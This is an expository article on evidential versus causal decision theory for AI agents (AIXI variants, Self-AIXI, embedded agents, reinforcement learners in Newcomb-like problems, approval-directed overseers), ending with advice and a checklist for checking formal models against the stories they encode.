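μ(s | h, a, e) = μ(s | h) · μ(a | s, h) · μ(e | s, h, a) / μ(a, e | h).

AIXI's rule has no factor for the probability of the action. Its environments specify only what follows an action, so an action cannot be more likely in one environment than in another. The agent's own actions are therefore never evidence about which environment it is in.

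Suppose the agent in the two-kitten example pets the first kitten and feels well afterwards. AIXI's rule lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 1/3, because infected agents feel well only half the time. The other rule raises it to 2/3, because infected agents are also four times as likely to pet the kitten. SAEDT, SPEDT and SCDT all use past actions as evidence in this way.

An agent like AIXI can still learn that its choices are correlated with the contents of a box, but it will treat the choice as the cause. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem ten times, tries both options, and the predictor is right every time. One hypothesis is that taking one box causes it to contain the million 99 percent of the time, and taking both causes it to be empty 99 percent of the time. Another is that a fair coin toss determines whether the box is filled. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of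 the first hypothesis by 0.99 / 0.5, so they grow by a factor of more than 900 over ten rounds. The agent will then take one box, as EDT recommends, although it has no concept of a predictor.

AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if its hypotheses include the true environment, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition fails when the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and an environment containing AIXI is not.

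### Mistaking one's own guess for an expert's choice

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter mentioned the alternative of treating the agent's actions as random variables too and conditioning on them. Language models do something similar when they continue a conversation, predicting each word from all earlier words, including their own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how conditioning on its own actions can mislead a system that learned by watching an expert.

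In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box:

```
prize  ← UNIFORM{1, 2}
choice ← prize
result ← CASE (choice, prize) OF
           equal   ↦ win
           unequal ↦ frog
```

This program predicts the expert perfectly. Now a system uses it to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. The program gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the system picks one at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on its choice, it gets

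P(prize = 1 | choice = 1) = 1,

and is certain that it will win. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 remains 1/2, and so does its chance of winning. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a *self-delusion*. Planning as inference has the same problem here, since a system that conditions on winning learns nothing about which box to open but becomes sure that it will win.

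Over many steps, the repair is to drop the factor for the system's own actions from the update rule, which turns it into AIXI's rule. To show the effect, the authors use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. A system that conditions on its own actions multiplies the odds that arm 3 is better than arm 1 by the following factors whenever it pulls arm 3:

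| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays out | 6 · 3 = 18 | 3 |
| The arm does not pay out | 6 · 1/3 = 2 | 1/3 |

Under conditioning, the system becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it, even if the arm never pays. In one of three sample runs, it chose a bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. Another run also settled on a bad arm, while all three runs with interventions found the best one. (The runs are more repetitive than the stated numbers would make likely. A system that imitates this expert should never choose any arm with a probability above 0.6.)

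The false conclusion in this example comes from applying a model of the expert to a system that knows less than the expert, so the example does not show that EDT is wrong. In an accurate model of the system, its choice is independent of where the prize is, and conditioning on the choice also gives 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own choice is correlated with what is in the box. An agent that took one box and treated this as an intervention would expect to find the million half the time, but if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent would nearly always find it. Intervening on past actions therefore corrects the system's error about the prize, but it discards real evidence in Newcomb's problem.

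For language models, the hidden state is what the writers of the training text knew but the model does not. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. It then treats its own sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu, and repeats the claim after the customer corrects it. Training a model on its own text would reinforce such errors. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation contains enough information about the hidden state.

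They also describe a way to train a system to treat its actions as interventions. At each step, the system predicts what the expert would do and acts on its own guess. The expert, who knows the hidden state, then reveals what they would have done. Training penalizes the system for having given that action a low probability. For percepts, the system learns to predict what happens. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because once the system acts differently from the recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the system's action may come from a different hidden state. Learning from recordings alone was still an open problem.

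### One model for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter analyzed the agent that Hutter had only mentioned, and called it *joint AIXI*. It uses a single universal mixture for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. When it acts, hypotheses that gave that action a high probability gain weight, so joint AIXI conditions on its own actions, as SAEDT requires.

Their main result is negative and concerns an environment that repeats each action back to the agent as the next percept. AIXI always gives the correct percepts a total probability above some fixed positive number, but for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions makes this probability fall to zero. No computer could generate that sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it, so the theorem does not show that the agent would fail in practice.

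Rescaling removes the problem in deterministic environments. The universal mixture is a subdistribution, meaning its probabilities can sum to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions to sum to 1 at every step, they converge to the correct percepts in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

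They also describe a compromise between the two kinds of learning. Each hypothesis predicts the next percept by conditioning on the action, but its weight changes only according to how well it predicted the percepts. This mixture seems to give some weight to both EDT and CDT, with both judged "by the standards of CDT".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further with joint prediction and applies it to worlds with several learning agents. Its hypotheses are *universes*, which give probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. If λ is a universe and ρ is the mixture of all universes, the update rule is

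w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(a, e | h).

The factor λ(a | h) makes the agent's actions evidence about the world, including other agents that resemble it. When choosing, the agent conditions on its next action. The paper gives two reasons for conditioning rather than intervening. Conditioning allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

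For example, such an agent could learn to cooperate when it plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs, and cares only about the current round. In one universe, the opponent is a copy that always makes the same choice as the agent, and in another, the opponent tosses a coin. Both universes give the agent's two actions equal probability. If the "copy" universe has weight w, the agent expects the choices to match with probability (1 + w)/2. As before, it cooperates if this probability is above 3/4, so w must be above 1/2.

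Suppose that w starts at 1/3 and the opponent really is a copy. Both players defect. Matching actions are twice as likely in the "copy" universe, so w rises to 1/2, where the two actions are equally good. After the actions match once more, w is 2/3. Cooperating is then worth about 1.67 and defecting about 1.33, so both players start to cooperate.

But this depends on which other universes the agent considers. If it had started with weight 0.4 on a copy and 0.6 on an opponent that always defects, it would defect, and so would the copy. Both universes predict this equally well, so the weights would never change. The two players would defect forever without making a wrong prediction about what actually happens.

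This is why the paper's main theorem concerns a *subjective* equilibrium. If the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, their behavior converges to a state in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs. These include beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices, and they may be wrong about choices it never makes. Under additional conditions, the agents also approach an equilibrium based on the true relations between them. Two copies of an agent can then cooperate, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma because each player takes the other's choice as fixed.

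The paper also proves that a preference for simple universes makes an agent's policy and its environment informative about each other. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because both can share part of the description. An agent with this preference will therefore suspect that other agents are like it before seeing any of them act. EDT and CDT differ on how much this should influence its choices.

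The grain-of-truth condition requires the agent's hypotheses to include universes with agents that use the same prediction method. One solution is a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Earlier researchers proved that such oracles exist and that a computer can approximate some of them with ever better guesses. The 2025 paper extends this approach to joint prediction and proves that another construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, exists.

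### Separate models of the self and the world

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own actions but keeps these predictions separate from its beliefs about the world. It has a mixture ξ of environments and a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. As in AIXI, a percept e multiplies the weight of each environment ν by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), where h is the history and a is the latest action. An action a multiplies the weight of each policy π by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h). If Self-AIXI pets a kitten, it learns from the action that it tends to pet kittens, but nothing about the parasite.

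AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI only compares its possible next actions, assuming that afterwards it will behave as ζ predicts. Whenever it finds a better action than the one it expected to take, ζ learns from this, so later predictions include the improvement. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

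Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero, where value is measured under the agent's mixture of environments. They assume that the agent's own policy is among those it considers, and that this policy is not much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjecture that the second assumption usually holds.

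Self-prediction could fail without such an assumption. Suppose that each day Self-AIXI can either take one coin or open a door, behind which a lever pays three coins. If it opened the door, it would certainly pull the lever. But if ζ assigns only a 0.2 probability to pulling the lever, the agent values opening the door at 0.6 coins and takes the single coin instead. Since the agent never reaches the lever, it may never discover that it would pull it.

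*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions of the original proof unjustified and proposes a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. In the example, this version would occasionally open the door, pull the lever and correct its prediction of its own behavior. The paper proves, without those assumptions, that this version eventually comes close to optimal behavior.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, which Catt and colleagues had not done. It also notes that Self-AIXI can be "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist", depending on how one defines the value of an action. This is expected with separate mixtures, because the agent's next action then does not influence its beliefs about the environment.

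### Agents that their environment computes

Even when the universe predicts the agent's actions, the agent still plans outside it, with unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read, change or delete them. They then have the environment run the code too, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

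If π₁ is the agent's initial program and πₜ is the content of its part of the environment at step t, the value of a sequence of such contents is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum is over all possible contents πₜ, ρ is a model of the environment, u is the utility and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts. The best agent is the initial program, up to a certain length, with the highest value.

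Orseau and Ring suggest, for example, a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, called the "heart", survives. Other moving patterns can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one that avoids them for longest. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and its boundary with the environment may disappear.

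This framework neither conditions nor intervenes on single actions, because the agent makes no choices outside the computation of the environment. The only choice is which initial program to write, and the programmers make it. If ρ gives probabilities only for what happens after the program has started, this choice is an intervention on the whole program, like replacing the definition of `AGENT` in the simulation version of Newcomb's problem. If a predictor reads the code after it is written, the best program would then take one box, because the code causally affects the prediction. But the programmers are also part of the environment. If ρ also predicted what they write, their choice of program would be evidence about the world, and the dispute over whether to condition or intervene would apply to that choice.

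Orseau and Ring offer a definition but do not prove that any agent learns to do well. They note that no agent can match every other agent in all environments once its code is part of the environment, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards every other agent but never that one. They rank programs by how well they do, whether or not those programs reason about themselves, and do not solve the problem of an agent that has to reason about its own reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

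### What learners converge to in Newcomb's problem

Practical learning agents usually have no explicit model of the world. Many keep an estimate of the average reward for each action in each situation, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars. Other drivers don't notice if one car drives cautiously for a day, but once they know that all cars of this type are cautious, they cut these cars off more often.

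In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will randomly draw from it. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box contains 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p,
both boxes: 10p + 5,
the whole policy: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

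The best policy is therefore always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so a learner that compares actions will shift towards taking both. The predictor adjusts, and the learner ends up with a reward of 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, then any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that the policy uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that stops exploring too early can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would earn.

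The learner behaves like a causal decision theorist although it only averages its past rewards. Its random draws work like an experiment because the predictor cannot foresee them, so they are independent of what is in the box. If the predictor instead forecasts each action directly with a fixed accuracy, the averages are the evidential values, and the same learner takes one box. Earlier work found that learners that estimate the value of whole policies also end up one-boxing. In both versions, the learner has no built-in decision theory, and the result depends on what the predictor can foresee and whether the learner estimates the value of single actions or whole policies.

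Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of "Death in Damascus", survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs nothing, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate cannot follow it, because it never mixes its actions evenly. A learner that uses a softmax can do better. When the authors changed the payoff for meeting Death in Aleppo to 5, the ratifiable policy was to go there with probability 2/3, since

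10 − 5 · 2/3 = 10 · 2/3.

In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the paper also gives a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never settle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing carries a large penalty, the simulated learners kept changing their behavior, and one type switched between actions in ever longer cycles.

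*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalizes these environments by letting them run a copy of the agent, so that rewards can depend on what the agent would do after a different history, for example if all its past rewards had been zero. One-boxing is the best strategy for Newcomb's problem in this setting too, but a given learner may not find it.

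### When an overseer computes the reward

A developer may have a person or program score each of the agent's actions, rather than have rewards come directly from the world. The way this overseer estimates success then also matters. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyzes an agent that maximizes such a score in a single decision. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and sets the score to the expected utility of the outcome, which it can calculate by conditioning on the agent's action or by intervening on it.

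Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, the overseer sees how much money the agent got. The overseer then learns nothing more about the payoff from the agent's act, so the evidential and causal calculations give the same score. An agent that wants a high score therefore has to predict how much money it will get, using its own decision theory.

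If the overseer sees only the act, the score for each act is fixed in advance. An overseer that conditions on the act gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a CDT agent will take one box, because its act causes the score. An overseer that intervenes on the act, and assigns probability 0.5 to the box being full, gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, so even an EDT agent will take both.

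| Overseer sees | Overseer's calculation | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the act | Conditions | One box | One box |
| Only the act | Intervenes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

This creates a problem for an overseer who believes in CDT. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that it probably got the million, so the conditional expectation is her most accurate estimate of how well it did. But if she uses this estimate as the score, she rewards the agent for a choice she considers wrong. To make it take both boxes, she has to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

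Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer assign scores before it sees any results. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and some information about the outcome, developers need to make sure the agent and the overseer follow the same decision theory.

The argument assumes that the agent already has a model of its situation and follows either EDT or CDT. The learners of Bell and colleagues start with neither a model nor a decision theory. If an overseer that sees only the act gave them fixed scores of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, their estimates would converge to these scores, and they would learn to take one box even though the predictor cannot foresee their random draws.

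## Checking that a formalization says what was meant

A program can be free of arithmetic errors and still describe a different problem from the one in the story. The checks below cover the model's structure, then the numbers the story doesn't specify, then the printed results.

### Move uncertainty into and out of the hidden state

A modeler can represent uncertainty about the world as part of the hidden state, which exists before the agent acts, or as chance in the environment, which the program samples afterwards. Everitt and colleagues point out that moving uncertainty from one to the other can change what CDT recommends without changing any probability that an observer could measure.

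To run this check on the common-cause program for Newcomb's problem, merge the full box and the empty box into a single hidden state. The program then draws the choice first and the contents afterwards:

```
choice ← UNIFORM{one, both}
box    ← CASE choice OF
           one  ↦ 0.99 full + 0.01 empty
           both ↦ 0.01 full + 0.99 empty
payoff ← PAY(box, choice)
```

Each combination of choice and payoff has the same probability as before, so the evidential values stay the same. The causal values do not:

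| | Evidential value, either program | Causal value, two hidden states | Causal value, one hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The causal agent now takes one box, because the merged program describes a world in which taking one box tends to fill it. A sign of this error is that the causal and evidential values have become identical. If a modeler merges the hidden states in each of the five test problems, SCDT makes the same choices as SAEDT in all of them. The choices of SAEDT and SPEDT never change, because their values depend only on the probabilities of actions and percepts.

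A partial merger is harder to notice. Suppose half of all infections in the kitten problem are severe and reduce utility by 20, and half are mild and don't affect it. Agents with a severe infection pet the kitten with probability 0.9, and agents with a mild one with probability 0.7. On average, an infection still reduces utility by 10, and infected agents still pet the kitten with probability 0.8.

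| | Evidential value | Causal value, states "infected" and "healthy" | Causal value, states "severe", "mild" and "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petting | −8 | −4.625 | −4 |
| Not petting | −1 | −2.5 | −5 |

With only two hidden states, a CDT agent leaves the kitten alone. Among infected agents, petting is a sign of a severe infection, and the two-state model treats this correlation as an effect of petting. The causal and evidential values differ, so the model lacks the symptom seen in Newcomb's problem, where the two values were equal.

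A modeler can test whether a state is too coarse by dividing it according to some factor that the act cannot influence, then recomputing the causal values. Call a set of states adequate if each state, together with an act, fixes the objective chances of the outcomes, and the agent's beliefs given that state and act match those chances. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that dividing adequate states into finer adequate ones leaves the causal value of every act unchanged. So if the values change, as they do for the two kinds of infection, the original states were too coarse. If a coin toss after the agent's choice determined the infection's severity, dividing the state would not change the values, and CDT would recommend petting the kitten in both models. Sjölander gives the related advice to include every common cause of two variables as its own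 variable.

The opposite mistake is to put something into the hidden state that the act influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Newcomb's problem with the states "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". If a modeler gives these states probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and applies the CDT formula, the values of one-boxing and two-boxing are again $990,000 and $11,000. But for any fixed prediction, changing the choice changes whether the prediction is right. Stalnaker's version of CDT avoids the error by using the probability that the prediction *would* be right if the agent took one box, which is the probability that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. If that probability is 1/2, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, as in the usual table.

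Everitt and colleagues write that it is still an open question what general principle should determine what belongs in the hidden state. Skyrms's version of CDT suggests including every causally relevant factor outside the agent's influence. This is enough for the box and kitten examples, where the order of events shows what the agent can influence. It is less helpful when the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that might overheat and that needs more computation for some actions than for others. A causal graph with a single node for the action omits the transistors that produce it, so it may also omit the heat generated by the computation.

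### Vary what the story leaves open

Newcomb's story specifies the payoffs, the order of events and roughly how often the predictor is right, but not how likely the box is to be full before the agent chooses. The kitten story does not specify how common the parasite is. Everitt and colleagues set both probabilities to 0.5. Varying them while keeping the rest of each model the same gives these ranges:

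| Problem | Recommendation | Initial probabilities for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | EDT takes one box | Full box: 0.00001 to 0.99999 |
| Newcomb | CDT takes both boxes | Any |
| Newcomb with a contract | SAEDT and SPEDT refuse to sign | Full box: above 0.023 |
| Newcomb with a contract | SCDT signs | Full box: below 0.699 |
| Toxoplasmosis | EDT does not pet | Infection: 0.029 to 0.971 |
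| Toxoplasmosis | CDT pets | Any |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | SAEDT sees the doctor | Infection: above 0.467 |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | SCDT sees the doctor | Infection: above 0.463 |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | SPEDT skips the doctor | Infection: below 0.548 |

The one-step results are robust, but in the doctor problem SAEDT and SPEDT differ only if the probability of infection is between 0.467 and 0.548. The example still proves that the two theories can differ, but it is no evidence that they often do.

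SPEDT's choice in the doctor problem also depends on a number with no meaning in the story, the probability of 0.5 for each of the two actions that do nothing. An encoding is at fault when changing such a number changes the recommendation. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, skipping the doctor would be worth −4.59 if the agent planned to take the likelier action and −2 if it planned to take the other. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent's choice would depend on which of the two actions it planned to take.

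The modeler also has to decide what to hold constant. The table fixes the probability of each choice given the contents of the box at 0.99 or 0.01, but the story specifies how often the predictor is right. If the modeler holds this at 99 percent for both one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT's values are always $990,000 and $11,000. The probability of a full box then depends on how common one-boxing is, and SCDT signs the contract only if less than about 70 percent of agents take one box.

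The predictor should also stay accurate when the agent's policy changes. If the agent can see the prediction, the modeler should run every possible policy through the program, including the one that always defies the prediction, and check how often the predictor is right. MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its choice. They want to avoid a circular dependency, in which no ordering of the program's lines works because the prediction and the choice each need the other as an input.

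Their framework also shows that CDT's choice depends on where the modeler intervenes. If CDT intervenes on the decision rule instead of the act, it takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem. When both boxes are transparent, it takes one box only if it also stops conditioning on what it sees. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it still defects unless the modeler also adds an arrow from the agent's policy to the copy's. A modeler who reports that "CDT cooperates" therefore needs to tell readers about both the intervention on the decision rule and the added arrow.

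In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) trace the whole dispute to an unstated modeling decision of this kind. In their account, one-boxers assume that the agent sets the probability of each choice and the predictor sets the probability of each prediction given the choice. Two-boxers assume that the agent can make its choice independent of the prediction. These assumptions are incompatible for any predictor that does better than chance, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Suppose the prediction is right with probability α for both choices. If the choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor is equally likely to forecast one-boxing whichever choice the agent makes, so α = 1 − α, and α = 1/2.

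The proof is a useful test for any program that draws the choice and the prediction independently. It does not resolve the paradox, because two-boxers need not accept the assumption. In the common-cause program, the choice depends on the same past as the prediction and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, yet CDT still takes both boxes.

Claims about which theory earns more can also depend on a number that the story omits. Sjölander compares a population that follows CDT with one that follows EDT, assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to take one box. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast, let x be the small prize and z the large one. People who follow CDT gain x for certain but lose z with additional probability Δ, so they do better on average if

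Δ < x / z.

With the usual payoffs, this means Δ must be below 0.001, so EDT does better on average even if the theory people follow only slightly affects the forecast.

### Recompute the printed results

Leike and Everitt wrote their code with exact fractions, so readers can compare its output with the paper digit by digit. The comparison reveals several slips in the paper's appendix:

| Printed | Correct | What reveals the slip |
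|---|---|---|
| CDT values two-boxing at $500,500 | $501,000 | The value must exceed that of one-boxing by exactly $1,000 |
| An agent that plans to skip the doctor and not pet falls ill immediately with probability 20/31 | 10/31 | It meets a kitten with probability 21/31, and the two must add up to 1 |
| The SPEDT agent knows that it "would pet the cat" | It would not pet the cat | The policy under evaluation is not to pet |
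| EDT takes one box if ε < 49.95 | ε < 0.4995 | ε is a probability |

None of these changes a choice. The appendix also calls ε the predictor's accuracy, although it is the error rate. A reader who therefore set ε to 0.99 would get $10,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing, so EDT would seem to recommend both boxes. The code labels ε correctly in the basic version of the problem. It also computes SCDT's values for the doctor problem, which the appendix does not.

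Similar slips occur elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues give a two-boxer's expected winnings as $11,000, but the sum in their footnote comes to $10,990 because it omits the extra $1,000 a two-boxer gets when the opaque box is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves out the same $1,000 in one line of its calculation for two-boxing, but neither omission changes the conclusion.

Two other slips do get the choice wrong. MacDermott and colleagues write in one sentence that CDT takes one box when both boxes are transparent, although their argument and summary table support taking both. Wolpert and Benford consider a variant in which the agent first picks which of the two sets of assumptions applies. Under the two-boxer's assumptions, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. This beats the certain $1,000,000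 available under the one-boxer's assumptions only if that probability is above 0.999. Otherwise, the agent should pick the one-boxer's assumptions and take one box. In a footnote, they instead say it should take both, which would earn $1,000.

Rerunning the paper's own code cannot reveal a mismatch between the formulas and the story. For instance, the meaningless actions in the doctor problem are in both the paper and the code. A more independent test is to list every complete history the story allows, with its probability and total utility, then take the histories that agree with a policy and average their utilities, weighted by probability. If the result differs from SPEDT's value, either the code contains an error or the model contains something that the story does not.

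### A checklist

- Encoding: Does everything that influences both the act and the outcome have its own variable? Would anything in the hidden state change if only the act changed? Does the program reproduce the probabilities that the story states?
- Evidence: What does the agent know when it chooses, including about its own motives? Does every act that EDT compares have a positive probability? Do the observations describe only what actually happened, or must they also hold after an intervention?
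- Intervention point: Does the intervention replace the act, the decision rule or the code that produces both the act and the prediction? Which variables may change as a result?
- Horizon: How many steps count? Do meaningless actions, added to make all histories equally long, affect any value? Which past and future actions does the agent treat as evidence, and will it still want to follow its plan at every later step?
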